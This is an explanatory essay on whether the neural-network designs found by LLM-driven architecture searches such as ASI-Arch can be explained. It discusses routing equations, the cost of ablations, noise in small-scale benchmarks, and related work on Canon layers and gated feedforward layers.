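The best ASI-Arch designs consist almost entirely of familiar parts, which should make them easy to read. Each design comes with a rationale in which the language model explains its changes. A person can learn what a layer computes by reading its code, but it takes experiments to find out whether the rationale is right about why the layer does well.

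The rationales are often harder to follow than the designs. Liu, Nan and colleagues printed two descriptions of each of two designs, one presented as the system's own and one in plain language. In the system's version, HybridGateFlow has "hierarchical hybrid gating with rich statistics for adaptive routing". In the plain version, it adds a short convolution, a long convolution and a direct copy of the input to the delta-rule output, computes a weight for each from statistical measures, and returns the weighted sum. An engineer could build a rough copy from the plain version but not from the system's.

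### Following a token through PathGateFusionNet

PathGateFusionNet, one of the five finalists, has the same four paths. Suppose its layer is processing the word "it" in the sentence "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big".

- The direct copy passes on the vector for "it" unchanged.
- The short convolution mixes that vector with those of the last few words, such as "suitcase" and "because".
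- The long convolution does the same over a longer stretch, which may reach back to the start of the sentence.
- The delta-rule memory receives a query computed from "it" and returns whatever earlier words stored under similar keys. If training has given "trophy" a suitable key, information about the trophy can come back this way.

For one head, the published description of the two-step router amounts to

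y_t = p_t x_t + (1 − p_t) [ a_t F_short(x)_t + b_t F_long(x)_t + c_t S_t q_t ], where a_t + b_t + c_t = 1

o_t = g_t y_t + ε u_t

Here p_t is the direct copy's share, g_t is the head's output gate, and ε u_t is the small connection that is always on. The description doesn't specify which signal u_t is or whether the output gate also applies to the connection, so a reader has to get both from the code.

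For one entry of the vectors, the four paths might return 2, 4, −1 and 6. If p is 0.3 and the other three shares are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the bracket is 1.2 − 0.2 + 3 = 4, and y is 0.6 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.4. With the output gate at 0.5, the mixture contributes 0.5 × 3.4 = 1.7.

A little algebra makes the design simpler still. A direct copy is a convolution that gives the current token a weight of one and every other token a weight of zero. If the two real convolutions are plain weighted sums of the same input, three of the four paths therefore merge into one filter:

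k_t = p_t k_copy + (1 − p_t)(a_t k_short + b_t k_long)

PathGateFusionNet is an adjustable filter beside a delta-rule memory. For each token, the router sets the filter's shape and how much of the memory to add.

Each part is easy to understand, but it is much harder to predict from the design how the work will be divided among the parts after training. The long convolution can do the same computation as the short one if its distant weights are zero, and the memory can store recent words as well as old ones. Two training runs might therefore produce models that divide the same work differently but perform equally well.

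Even the router's shares can mislead someone who inspects a trained network. A path with a share of 0.1 that returns 50 contributes 5 to the output, while a path with a share of 0.9 that returns 2 contributes 1.8. The shares don't measure how much each path contributes unless the layer first brings all the paths to a common scale.

### Parts that only steady the training

The four paths have a clear purpose, since each brings in information from a different range of the text. Other parts of the finalists are there to keep training from going wrong. In PathGateFusionNet, the small permanent connection keeps a route through the layer open for training even when the gates are nearly shut.

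HierGateNet uses floors. One common way to impose a floor f_i on the share of path i is

share_i = f_i + (1 − Σ_j f_j) s_i

where s_i is the share the softmax would have given it. With four paths and a floor of 0.05 for each, a path with s_i = 0.001 gets a share of 0.0508. The signal that training sends back to a path is proportional to its share, so this path receives about fifty times as much of it as it would without the floor.

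HierGateNet learns its floors, so training can lower them. They guarantee that a path stays open only if the code keeps them above zero, which a reader has to check line by line.

AdaMultiPathGateNet penalizes uneven shares using their entropy, −Σ s_i ln s_i, which is higher when the router spreads the signal more evenly. Four equal shares have an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17. The penalty is used only during training, so someone who reads only the steps that turn input into output would not see it.

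Claims about stabilisers are fairly easy to test. If the floors work as described, removing them should make some path's share fall towards zero early in training, which a researcher could observe. The 2025 paper gives benchmark scores for the finalists but not the shares their routers assigned to each path by the end of training.

### How long it would take to read them all

Suppose a specialist in linear attention needs two hours per design to read the program, write out its equations and compare them with the rationale. The equations are needed because they show when a design, such as EvoPrompting's QuadNodeMinMax, doesn't do what its name suggests. At this rate, the 105 successful designs would take 210 hours, or a little over five working weeks. All 1,773 would take one person about 3,550 hours, or a year and nine months.

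The real figure could be much lower because a child usually keeps much of its parent's code. If the specialist needs two hours for each of the first twenty designs and half an hour for each later one, the successful designs take about 83 hours and the full set about 920, or less than six months. These rates are guesses, but even at half that speed, the number of designs would not stop a small team from reading them all.

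People can estimate how reliable the rationales are without reading every design. Reading 50 designs drawn at random would take 100 hours at the slower rate, and would be enough to estimate, to within about 14 percentage points, the share of rationales that misdescribe their code.

### When the rationale is written

Liu, Nan and colleagues describe the order of work in two ways. In the main text, the Researcher proposes a rationale and then implements it. The instructions given to the Researcher also ask for a design strategy before the code, but they make the code the primary product, and the written rationale follows as "secondary validation of implemented innovations". The text that the system stores, and that later agents read, describes a program that already exists.

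An explanation written after the design can still be correct. Human researchers also try things and work out the argument later. But a language model can produce a plausible justification for almost any program, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the reasons it gives shaped the design.

However, the Researcher writes the rationale before the network trains, and its instructions require it to include the expected improvements, so the rationale can serve as a prediction. The team of sixteen agents that found Context-First DeltaNet also had to state in each proposal what result would count against the idea.

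### Explanations of near-chance scores

After training, the Analyzer explains the result. Its instructions sensibly require it to support its claims with evidence, admit failures, and check whether similar changes had similar effects in related experiments. It must also provide "mechanistic explanations" for improvements and declines, and connect them to specific code.

The Analyzer has to explain the results of the search's small networks, which can barely do the tests. According to the reference scores in its instructions, DeltaNet at this size answered 5 of 1,500 questions correctly on the three tests of extracting information from text, and Gated DeltaNet answered 3. The description of HybridGateFlow mentions better "extraction", but tests this difficult could hardly have detected an improvement.

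The scores on multiple-choice questions look better, but many are close to what guessing would give. Each question in PIQA and WinoGrande has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. On BoolQ, DeltaNet scored 36.4% and Gated DeltaNet 37.0%, about the same as always answering "no".

The reference scores also let us test the evidence the Analyzer would have. We can treat Gated DeltaNet as a child of DeltaNet and compare its lead over DeltaNet in the small test with its lead when both models had 340 million weights and had trained on 15 billion tokens.

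| Benchmark | Gated DeltaNet's lead, 20 million weights | Its lead, 340 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-easy | +5.0 | −0.04 |
| PIQA | +3.6 | +0.65 |
| WinoGrande | −4.8 | +0.31 |
| BoolQ | +0.6 | +7.89 |
| ARC-challenge | 0.0 | −2.22 |

In the small networks, those with the fading gate score higher on science questions and physical common sense but lower on resolving pronouns. In the larger networks, all three differences nearly vanish and two others appear. An analyst who saw only the small networks might conclude that the gate causes the first three differences, and could easily propose a mechanism, such as fading erasing the noun that a pronoun refers to.

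Chance alone can explain the pattern in the small networks. With 500 questions per benchmark, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 3 points if the two networks' errors are independent. Two equally good networks would then differ by more than one standard error on two or three of the eight multiple-choice benchmarks. DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet differed by that much on three.

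Training loss is a better guide, but it can also mislead. Gated DeltaNet had a lower loss than DeltaNet at most of the recorded steps, but the two tied at step 1,500, and Gated DeltaNet had the higher loss at step 1,300. An explanation of how the gate affects learning could therefore depend on which steps it used.

The Analyzer's instructions include one run of each baseline and no estimate of how much scores vary between seeds. It must also describe results in words rather than numbers, as in "commonsense reasoning improved significantly", so a reader can't tell whether the gain was half a point or five. Another language model shortens the report before the Researcher sees it, writing a new summary for every cycle. Liu, Nan and colleagues welcome the small variations this introduces because they encourage more varied designs. But each step also makes the Researcher's information about the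 measurements less direct.

According to the classifier, the best designs drew more of their ideas from such reports than the other designs did. Liu, Nan and colleagues took this as proof that breakthroughs require a deeper understanding than reusing past successes does. But it doesn't show that the reports were correct. The Analyzer might wrongly attribute a low score to weak memory, and the Researcher might respond by adding a convolution that helps for unrelated reasons.

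To measure directly how often the Analyzer explains noise, one could train the same architecture twice from different seeds, rename one copy, make harmless changes to its code, and present the two as parent and child. Any mechanism the Analyzer then offered for the difference in score would be wrong. By the paper's figures, each pair would take about 11 hours of processor time. Liu, Nan and colleagues report no such test.

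### Two changes at once

The Analyzer's comparison of a design with its relatives can replace an ablation only if each relative differs from the design in a single part. Suppose a parent has a loss of 3.450, and its child, which has a new gate and a wider convolution, reaches 3.430. There are at least three possible explanations for the lower loss.

| Account | Gate alone | Convolution alone | Both together |
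|---|---|---|---|
| The gate does all the work | −0.020 | 0 | −0.020 |
| The gate does harm, and the convolution makes up for it | +0.010 | −0.030 | −0.020 |
| The two help only in combination | 0 | 0 | −0.020 |

A sibling design may not show which change helped. Suppose one has the same gate and a new normalisation, and reaches a loss of 3.440. Both designs with the gate beat the parent, but the gate could still be harmful. The losses would be the same if the gate adds 0.010, the convolution removes 0.030 and the normalisation removes 0.020. Each new sibling provides another measurement but often introduces another unknown effect. Training the parent once with only the gate and once with only the convolution would show the effect of each, apart from seed noise.

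The finalists also have this problem. FusionGatedFIRNet has independent gates, which are meant to stop its paths competing as they do in PathGateFusionNet. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text is lower than PathGateFusionNet's, both at 340 million weights (26.37 against 26.76) and at 1.3 billion. This is consistent with the rationale for the gates, but FusionGatedFIRNet's learned fading factor could account for some or all of the difference.

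### Three tests of a rationale

An explanation deserves more trust if the language model predicted the result before training, if removing the part named as the cause also removes the gain, and if the effect appears again at another scale. Each test can catch errors that the others miss.

A prediction is a useful test of an explanation only if it is hard to get right by luck. About three in four of ASI-Arch's designs passed its first filter, so a Researcher that always predicted an improvement would usually have been right without understanding the designs. A useful prediction is narrower, for example that scores will improve on one benchmark and stay the same on another, or that one path's share will grow on long texts. ASI-Arch's records contain the expected improvements and the results, but Liu, Nan and colleagues don't report how often the two agreed.

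**Removal.** For each finalist, one change would test the main reason given for its design.

| Design | Reason given | Version to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| PathGateFusionNet | Routing in two steps balances local and long-range information | The same four paths with a single softmax |
| ContentSharpRouter | A learned temperature prevents early gate collapse | The temperature fixed at 1 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | Independent gates let several paths open fully at once | A softmax router, with the fading factor kept |
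| HierGateNet | Floors keep the delta-rule path alive | All floors set to zero |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | A penalty on uneven shares keeps the paths diverse | The penalty removed |

By the 2025 paper's figures, each retest of a model with 340 million weights took about 25 hours of processor time. Comparing a finalist with its altered version, with five runs of each, would therefore take about 250 hours. All five comparisons would take about 1,250 hours, or about 6% of the processor time used by the search and its retests.

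PathGateFusionNet has four paths, a second routing step, an output gate and a permanent connection. Finding out which of these seven parts matter by removing each in turn, with five runs of every version and of the full design, would take 1,000 hours. Reading all the successful designs would take a few weeks, but testing 105 designs of similar complexity in this way would take 105,000 hours, over five times as many as the search and its retests took.

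The results of removal tests are also easy to misread. Removing a convolution makes the network slightly smaller, which could raise the loss by itself, so the altered version should add the same number of weights elsewhere. When two parts do overlapping jobs, removing either may do no harm because the other compensates. Someone who tested only single removals would wrongly conclude that the network needs neither. Even if removing a part raises the loss, this shows only that the part matters, and the stated explanation of why it matters could still be wrong.

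The ranking of the designs changed with the size of the network. In the small test, HyenaMAFR had the highest accuracy of all the listed designs, 4.09 points above Gated DeltaNet. With 340 million weights, its lead over Gated DeltaNet was 1.28 points, which is typical of the list, while OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter's lead rose from 0.43 points to 2.48, the highest on the list. An explanation of why HyenaMAFR did best in the small test would therefore mostly have been about luck, or about something that matters only in very small networks.

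### A system that keeps score of its hypotheses

Some newer systems keep more careful records of their explanations. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes HypoExplore, which designs image networks and stores each explanation as a separate hypothesis. Before the system stores a hypothesis, it checks that the hypothesis names a specific mechanism, that an experiment could refute it, that it is not already stored, and that an agent could act on it.

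In each round, the program picks a parent network that is accurate and quick to train and still has untested hypotheses. An agent then designs a child to test one of them. After training, one agent studies the accuracy and loss curves, another looks at the misclassified images, and a third attributes the change in accuracy to specific differences between parent and child. A further agent combines their findings and decides whether the result supports or contradicts each hypothesis, and how strongly, on a scale w from 0 to 1. The program updates its confidence c by

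c + ηw(1 − c) if the evidence supports the hypothesis

c − ηwc if the evidence contradicts it

where η is a fixed learning rate. Every hypothesis starts at 0.5. Suppose η is 0.5 and w is always 0.8. One supporting result raises the confidence to 0.70, and a contradicting result then lowers it to 0.42. If the same two results arrive in the opposite order, the confidence falls to 0.30 and then rises to 0.58. The score is therefore not a probability in the usual sense, because it gives more weight to recent evidence. When the program chooses which promising hypotheses to test next, it uses running totals of the evidence for and against each one, and these do not depend on the order.

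The search started from five root designs, and the decisive progress came in one branch. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 18.91% for the root to 94.11% for the best design, which adds a small set of learned global vectors to the network. Koo and colleagues found that the confidence scores became better predictors as evidence accumulated, and that principles learned in one branch carried over to others.

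That is progress on the prediction test, because the system predicts a number before each experiment and the predictions are informative. It is also a weaker version of the scale test, because a principle that helps in several unrelated designs is less likely to depend on a quirk of one design.

But a hypothesis can predict well for the wrong reason. Suppose the hypothesis is that global vectors help because they capture an object's shape. If they usually raise accuracy, confidence in the hypothesis will grow, even if they actually help by making training more stable. HypoExplore's comparisons also share the Analyzer's weakness and may add to it, because a coding agent tunes the training settings of each new network. A parent and child can then differ in those settings as well as in their architecture. If these differences skew several results in the hypothesis's favor, the formula counts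 each one as further support. With the values above, three supporting results raise the confidence to 0.89.

### A family tree of designs

*EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) starts from nothing and stores every network it trains in a family tree, where each link records the change from parent to child. A person can then read a finished design as a series of steps, each with its score, which is easier than reading the whole program at once.

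One of the three kinds of change the system proposes is a "subtractive simplification", which removes a part that seems to contribute little. The child trains without that part and gets its own score, so the search tests removals as it runs. Removing useless parts should also make designs shorter and easier to read. ASI-Arch also instructs its Researcher to remove or rework old features, but the removal may come in the same step as several additions.

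These removals are still a limited test of the explanations. The language model chooses parts that it already predicts are unimportant, so the parts it identifies as reasons for the design's success are less likely to be removed. The system's reward can also include a bonus for small networks, so a removal could raise the reward even if it slightly lowers accuracy. Accuracy is therefore a better measure than reward of what the removed part did.

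The tree offers some protection against lucky scores. The program decides which branch to extend by averaging the best rewards in each family, meaning a design and all its descendants. If the rewards are 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 and the program averages the top half, the family's value is 0.7. The maximum alone would be 0.9, which might be a fluke. Yu and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that a growing family can keep a high value only if a steady fraction of its members do well. A change whose descendants keep scoring well is therefore better supported than one that produced a single high score.

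At the end, the system picks three designs from the main line of descent, retrains them from scratch, and only then uses the test images. The resulting error rates were 2.05% on CIFAR-10 and 15.09% on CIFAR-100, lower than those of the competing search methods. In a controlled comparison on CIFAR-10, the method also beat three alternatives: generating designs directly, always continuing from the best child, and judging families by their plain average. These results support the family tree as a way to find accurate networks. To test the language model's judgement of what matters in those networks, one could ask it to rank the parts of a finished design by importance, then remove each part in turn and check whether the losses in accuracy follow the same order.

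## Could researchers explain why the discovered designs work?

Even a correct ranking of a network's parts would only be the start of an explanation. A full explanation answers four questions, which the delta rule can illustrate:

- **Which component matters?** A network retrained without the delta rule scores worse.
- **Which ability does the component improve?** With the delta rule, the network gets better at replacing an old fact with a new one.
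- **Why does the mathematics give that ability?** The update subtracts what the memory already returns under a key, so the old value doesn't stay mixed into the new one.
- **Does the account predict new cases?** It should tell a researcher, before any training, which other models the delta rule will help and on what kind of text.

Testing a rationale by prediction and removal shows whether it is right. These four questions are about how much it would explain if it were right. For many of their own designs, people have answered only the question about components.

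### A standard design without an explanation

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested a change to the Transformer's feedforward step. The ordinary step multiplies a token's vector x by a matrix, applies a simple function f to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Shazeer's version also multiplies x by a third matrix and uses the two products to gate each other:

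ordinary: f(xW) W_2

gated: (f(xW) ⊙ xV) W_2

Shazeer narrowed the gated layer from 3,072 entries to 2,048 so that the number of weights stayed the same. The table shows the loss on held-back text, and a lower loss is better. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and GELU and Swish are smoother versions of it.

| Function f | Ordinary | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.633 |
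| Swish | 1.683 | 1.636 |

The multiplication clearly matters much more than the choice of function. A gated version with no function reached a loss of 1.648. Shazeer trained four shorter runs of each version, and their losses varied by about 0.01 or less, so gains of 0.03 to 0.05 are too large to be seed noise. These results show which component matters better than most of the evidence for discovered designs does. But Shazeer offered "no explanation" of why the gated layers work and attributed their success to "divine benevolence".

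*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) reproduced the gain. The gated GELU layer lowered the final loss from 1.865 to 1.807, while GELU without a gate reached 1.863. The same comparison included the Evolved Transformer, which an evolutionary search had found before language models were used to search for architectures. Its loss was 1.890, worse than the ordinary Transformer's, though it used about 13% less computation.

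PaLM, Llama and Mistral all adopted gated feedforward layers before there was evidence about which abilities the gate affects. Allen-Zhu later reported that gated layers store about 30% less knowledge when a network sees each fact only 100 times, but do slightly better at tasks that manipulate stored facts.

### A correct mechanism that explained too little

Allen-Zhu's work on short convolutions goes further than most attempts to explain an architecture. A Canon layer is the four-token short convolution described earlier, except that the recommended version adds the result to the token's own vector:

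h′_t = h_t + w_0 ⊙ h_t + w_1 ⊙ h_{t-1} + w_2 ⊙ h_{t-2} + w_3 ⊙ h_{t-3}

If one entry of the vector is 2 for the current token and was 4, 1 and 3 for the three before it, and the weights are 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, a Canon layer adds the weighted values to the current one, giving 2 + 0.2 + 2 + 0.2 + 0 = 4.4. Canon layers can go before or inside the attention or recurrent step, and before or inside the feedforward step. Using all four places increases the number of weights in a Transformer by less than 0.2%. In small tests, even Canon layers with fixed random weights helped a lot.

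It is easy to see why a Canon layer should help, because it does a job that would otherwise take an attention layer. Suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", and the network has to predict "Curie". The network can't look ahead from the first "Marie", so one attention layer must copy "Marie" into the position of "Curie", and another can then find that position by searching for "Marie". A Canon layer does the copying without attention. In a test on copying 500 tokens, a Transformer with one layer needed vectors of at least 128 entries, but 16 were enough with either a second layer or Canon.

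This account is correct but incomplete, because the mechanism it describes saves at most one layer of attention. In Allen-Zhu's small experiments, Canon layers let Transformers follow two to four times as many steps of reasoning. Putting Canon layers only in the first block recovered a small fraction of that gain. In some cases, the learning curves for one-step questions were almost the same with and without Canon layers, and only the harder questions improved.

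Allen-Zhu therefore proposed a different explanation, that Canon layers make longer chains easier to learn. A network learns one-step questions first, then two-step questions, and so on. To learn a longer chain, it has to improve what it computed at earlier tokens and in lower layers, and Canon layers give the training signal a short route back to those tokens. The evidence is indirect, mainly the learning curves and the first-block test. Still, this explanation fits the results better than the copying account, which is mathematically correct but doesn't explain most of the gain.

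### Small tasks that predicted large runs

Allen-Zhu measured these effects with five artificial tasks, each meant to isolate one skill. The networks had at most about 100 million weights.

- **Depo** tests the depth of reasoning. The text lists arrows such as A → B, B → C and C → D, and the network must say what lies three arrows on from A without writing the steps down.
- **Brevo** tests breadth. The network reads a list of dependencies and must name everything that a given item depends on, in a workable order.
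- **Capo** measures how many bits of invented biographies a network can store per weight.
- **Mano** tests the use of stored facts through arithmetic in which only the remainder after division by 23 counts. For example, 5 × 7 + (3 − 9) is 29, so the answer is 6.
- **Lano** tests whether a network can learn an artificial grammar in which nearby tokens don't settle how to parse a sentence.

The original GLA had no short convolution and could follow only one arrow. With Canon layers, it could follow four and matched or beat Mamba2 overall. Mamba2 has its own short convolution. When Allen-Zhu removed it, Mamba2 fell to the level of the original GLA, so this small part had contributed more than the recurrence Mamba2 is known for. Gated DeltaNet depended less on its convolution. Without it, the model failed at arithmetic and grammar but did about as well as before on arrows and dependencies.

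These results suggested that much of the advantage of newer linear models over GLA came from local mixing. Allen-Zhu then tested this on a trillion tokens of real text. The three linear models had the same memory size and the same split of weights between parts, and at any given learning rate they were trained on the same data in the same order. All three kept a built-in short convolution when Canon layers were added. GLA and Gated DeltaNet also had smaller output gates than their original versions. The table gives the average accuracy on 13 benchmarks without and with Canon layers.

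| Model | 1.3 billion weights | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLA | 56.9 → 59.7 | 63.0 → 64.2 | 67.6 → 68.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 58.0 → 59.4 | 63.7 → 64.2 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| Mamba2 | 58.1 → 58.1 | 62.4 → 63.6 | 67.3 → 67.2 |
| Transformer | 57.7 → 58.9 | 62.3 → 63.8 | 66.9 → 67.7 |

With Canon layers, GLA matches Gated DeltaNet to within 0.3 points at every size and beats Mamba2 by 0.6 to 1.6 points. At 8 billion weights, however, Gated DeltaNet led GLA by only 0.4 points without Canon layers, so there was little difference to explain. The training losses are more convincing, because GLA's loss stayed above Gated DeltaNet's at every size without Canon layers, and the two curves nearly coincide with them. The curves' small bumps also line up, but this is expected of models that read the same batches in the same order.

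The tie isn't complete, because Gated DeltaNet still scores one point higher on MMLU at 8 billion weights and has lower perplexity on LAMBADA at the two smaller sizes. Adding Canon layers to Mamba2 at 1.3 billion weights lowered its MMLU score by 2.3 points, which we would not expect from the local-mixing account.

Equal scores also don't prove that two mechanisms do the same thing. Allen-Zhu asks whether the delta rule corrects stored facts or only makes the last few tokens easier to retrieve, and the benchmark averages can't be used to tell which. A better test would use texts that give a person's address and, 2,000 tokens later, a new one. If the delta rule corrects stored facts, Gated DeltaNet should beat GLA on these texts even when both have Canon layers.

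Findings from the small tasks mostly held up in the large runs, which confirmed five of the seven that Allen-Zhu lists. The evidence for a sixth, about output gates, comes from trials that Allen-Zhu did not report. The large runs could not test the seventh, that linear models are slower to learn questions with several steps, because almost no model learned even two-step questions. It is also unclear whether every prediction was made before the large runs. Allen-Zhu added the Gated DeltaNet experiments to the earlier paper after a conference had accepted it, and the current version of that paper mentions early results from the large runs.

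### A weakness that the benchmarks missed

With Canon layers, GLA and Gated DeltaNet had higher benchmark averages than the Transformers at every size. Allen-Zhu then gave the same models five sentences, each giving a person's birth year, and asked for one of the years. Every model scored at least 99% when the text contained nothing else. With 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text between the sentences, the Transformers scored at least 99.5%, but the linear models scored between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, the best linear model with 8 billion weights scored 68%, while both Transformers of that size stayed above 97%.

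The memory is far larger than five names and years require, so lack of space doesn't explain the failure. The experiment shows which ability the models lack, but Allen-Zhu can't say whether they fail to store the years or fail to read them back.

The usual retrieval test, which hides an odd sentence in a long text, mostly did not show the problem. With 500 tokens of filler, every model scored above 99%. Allen-Zhu argues that models do well because a sentence about a "special magic number" stands out from the surrounding text, which gives them a strong signal to keep it that an ordinary fact would not.

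Researchers can explain a discovered design's abilities only if somebody has measured them. The ASI-Arch benchmarks include some reading comprehension but nothing that isolates this skill. The search that found Context-First DeltaNet rewarded retrieval, but measured it with the kind of hidden-item tests that Allen-Zhu found misleading.

### Could local mixing explain the ASI-Arch designs?

Xu and colleagues attribute the finalists' gains to more adaptive routing among the paths. All five finalists also add convolution paths to DeltaNet, so local mixing could also explain the gains. This is an inference from Allen-Zhu's results, which cover neither plain DeltaNet nor any ASI-Arch design.

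The baseline DeltaNet already had some local mixing, from short convolutions spanning four tokens. But Allen-Zhu's linear models also had built-in convolutions, and most of them still gained from more. At 1.3 billion weights, Canon layers lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text by 2.1% for Gated DeltaNet and 4.7% for GLA. FusionGatedFIRNet's perplexity was about 7% below DeltaNet's. If extra local mixing would help DeltaNet about as much as it helped those two models, it could account for roughly 30 to 65% of FusionGatedFIRNet's improvement. The estimate is crude because Allen-Zhu's models trained on at least ten times as much text.

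FusionGatedFIRNet also has a longer convolution, independent gates, a learned fading factor and possibly more weights, and any of these could account for the rest. The kind of comparison Allen-Zhu used for GLA and Gated DeltaNet would help separate their effects. A researcher would train DeltaNet, FusionGatedFIRNet and three altered networks, adjusted to have the same number of weights. Canon layers would go only before and inside the layer that ASI-Arch was allowed to change.

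| Altered network | Result if local mixing explains the gain | Result if routing explains it |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet with Canon layers | About as good as FusionGatedFIRNet | Still well behind it |
| FusionGatedFIRNet with Canon layers | Little further gain | About the same gain as DeltaNet gets from them |
| FusionGatedFIRNet without its convolution paths | About as good as DeltaNet | Keeps most of its lead |

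The truth could lie between the two columns. Testing a version with only the long convolution removed would show whether its greater reach matters. At the earlier estimate of about 100 processor-hours per run on 15 billion tokens, five runs of each of the five networks would take about 2,500 hours and cost roughly $6,000. Slower layers and a separate search for each network's best learning rate would raise the cost.

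The routers need a separate test. In GLA and Gated DeltaNet, the original output gate can take up a third of the recurrent layer's weights. Allen-Zhu suspected that training would teach such a gate only simple things, like turning a few signals down. Replacing it with a gate that had under 1% as many weights, and using the freed weights elsewhere in the layer, produced stronger models, though Allen-Zhu did not publish that comparison. A router that sets shares for every token and every head may similarly learn nearly constant shares. Researchers could check by fixing each path's share at its average, retraining, and measuring how much the score drops.

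### What the transfer experiment tests

An explanation of why the ASI-Arch designs work should also apply to other models. ASI-Arch distilled rules, mostly about routing, gating and stability, from its 105 successful designs. The system used these rules to rewrite three models, which offers a partial test. Xu and colleagues reported one selected variant of each model.

| Model | Average accuracy | Gain | LAMBADA perplexity |
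|---|---|---|---|
| GLA | 45.55 → 47.60 | +2.05 | 53.44 → 36.08 |
| Mamba2 | 47.84 → 48.19 | +0.35 | 40.09 → 38.46 |
| HGRN2 | 47.67 → 47.81 | +0.14 | 36.02 → 38.31 |

The improvement to GLA is too broad to be luck. Accuracy rose on seven of the eight benchmarks, and perplexity on Wikipedia text fell by 11%. The other two gains could be noise, especially since each variant was selected from multiple candidates, and HGRN2's perplexity on LAMBADA got worse.

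Xu and colleagues suggest that GLA gained most because its structure resembles DeltaNet's and because the other two models were already heavily optimised. Another possible reason is that the GLA baseline had no short convolution. Xu and colleagues describe the convolutions in their DeltaNet but don't say whether GLA had one. The original GLA had none, and the one its developers later added to their code is off by default. Xu and colleagues used a training framework from the same developers, so their baseline may well have lacked one too. In Allen-Zhu's runs on 100 billion tokens, GLA without a short convolution was one of the few linear models that did clearly worse than the rest. If the rewritten GLA gained a convolution, much of the 2.05-point gain may come from an improvement that GLA's developers had already made.

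HGRN2 gained almost nothing, although its original design also appears to lack a short convolution. If the baseline followed that design, the missing convolution can't fully explain GLA's gain. The simpler explanation, that the rules just brought a weak model up to the usual level, fits all three results.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the rules explain anything. Xu and colleagues explained the uneven gains only after seeing them and did not predict GLA's gain beforehand. The agents also received all the rules together, so the gain can't be traced to any one rule. And the language model may have been able to improve GLA without the rules, since its training data probably included papers on short convolutions. A better experiment would start from a GLA with a short convolution and give the same agents the distilled rules, rules distilled from failed designs, or no rules. If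 agents without rules did equally well, the gain would come from the language model's general knowledge.

### One added part or many

Context-First DeltaNet is easier to explain than FusionGatedFIRNet because its main new part, the context vector, has one function, absorbing part of what the stored values have in common. Liu and colleagues could derive its effect on the matrix from a few equations. The search also trained versions with each order of correction, which is close to an ablation of the order, but it ran each version only once.

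The theory explains the design's abilities less clearly. Most of its winning score came from retrieval, but the vector adds the same amount to every answer, so it can't by itself distinguish one stored item from another. Perhaps the matrix stores individual items more accurately when the vector stores their common part instead. Researchers could test this on artificial sequences by varying the size of the part that the stored values have in common. If this explanation is right, Context-First DeltaNet's lead over Gated DeltaNet-2 should grow with the common part and disappear when there is none.

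Such a test is much harder to state for a design with many interacting parts. If PathGateFusionNet improves on long texts, the cause could be the long convolution, the delta-rule memory or the router, and an explanation that fits any of them rules out very little. Its seven main parts form 21 pairs and can be included or left out in 128 combinations, while a design with one added part has only two versions to compare.

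But an explanation can fit existing theory and still be wrong, as the copying explanation of Canon layers was. The hypothesis for why Context-First DeltaNet works is better than those for the ASI-Arch finalists, but it hasn't been tested yet.

No independent group appears to have published an ablation or a mechanistic study of any design from these searches. Xu and colleagues released the code of all 105 ASI-Arch designs, so other researchers could study those, but they may have had little reason to study networks that nobody uses.

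### Will explanation become harder or easier?

Discovered designs may be harder to explain partly because there are so many of them. Allen-Zhu used about 1.2 million processor-hours on the 64 final runs, most of them to find out what one small component does in four kinds of model. A single search can produce a hundred new designs in far less time. Designs that descend from a long line of earlier ones are harder still, because a part that helped an early version may stay in the code after later changes have made it useless. A design with 20 added parts also has 190 pairs of parts that might interact.

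Companies may also keep their searches private. If a company releases a model's weights and code, outsiders can read the model's architecture but can't see the designs that failed. Those failures are often the best evidence of why a part is there. For example, a researcher who knew that 30 versions without a certain gate had failed to train would not have to guess what the gate was for.

The agents that write new designs can also test them by removing components. This is usually a smaller edit than inventing a component, and the same system can train and score the result overnight. Using small tasks keeps the computing time manageable. One run on Allen-Zhu's artificial tasks takes about 10 to 128 processor-hours. Testing a design on all five tasks, at three levels of difficulty and four model sizes, would take 60 runs, or between 600 and about 7,700 processor-hours. The upper figure is about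 a fifth of the time needed to train one model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens.

Language models are also getting better at the mathematics. An agent could probably have found that most of QuadNodeMinMax cancels out, since that takes a few lines of algebra. Predicting what a network will learn is harder. Allen-Zhu writes that "existence is cheap; learnability is everything", meaning that a design may be able to express a computation that training never finds. Even if agents could prove what a layer can compute, they would still have to run experiments to find out what it computes after training.

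The questions about components and abilities should become easier to answer for any design that somebody studies, because the work is mostly editing, training and scoring. It is less certain that anyone will do this work. The searches described here reward higher scores, and none rewards a correct explanation. Liu and colleagues come closest, since each of their agents had to name a result that would count against its idea. A search could go further by having each agent record, before every removal run, how much it expects each benchmark to change. After a few hundred runs, researchers could check whether these forecasts were more accurate than always guessing no change.
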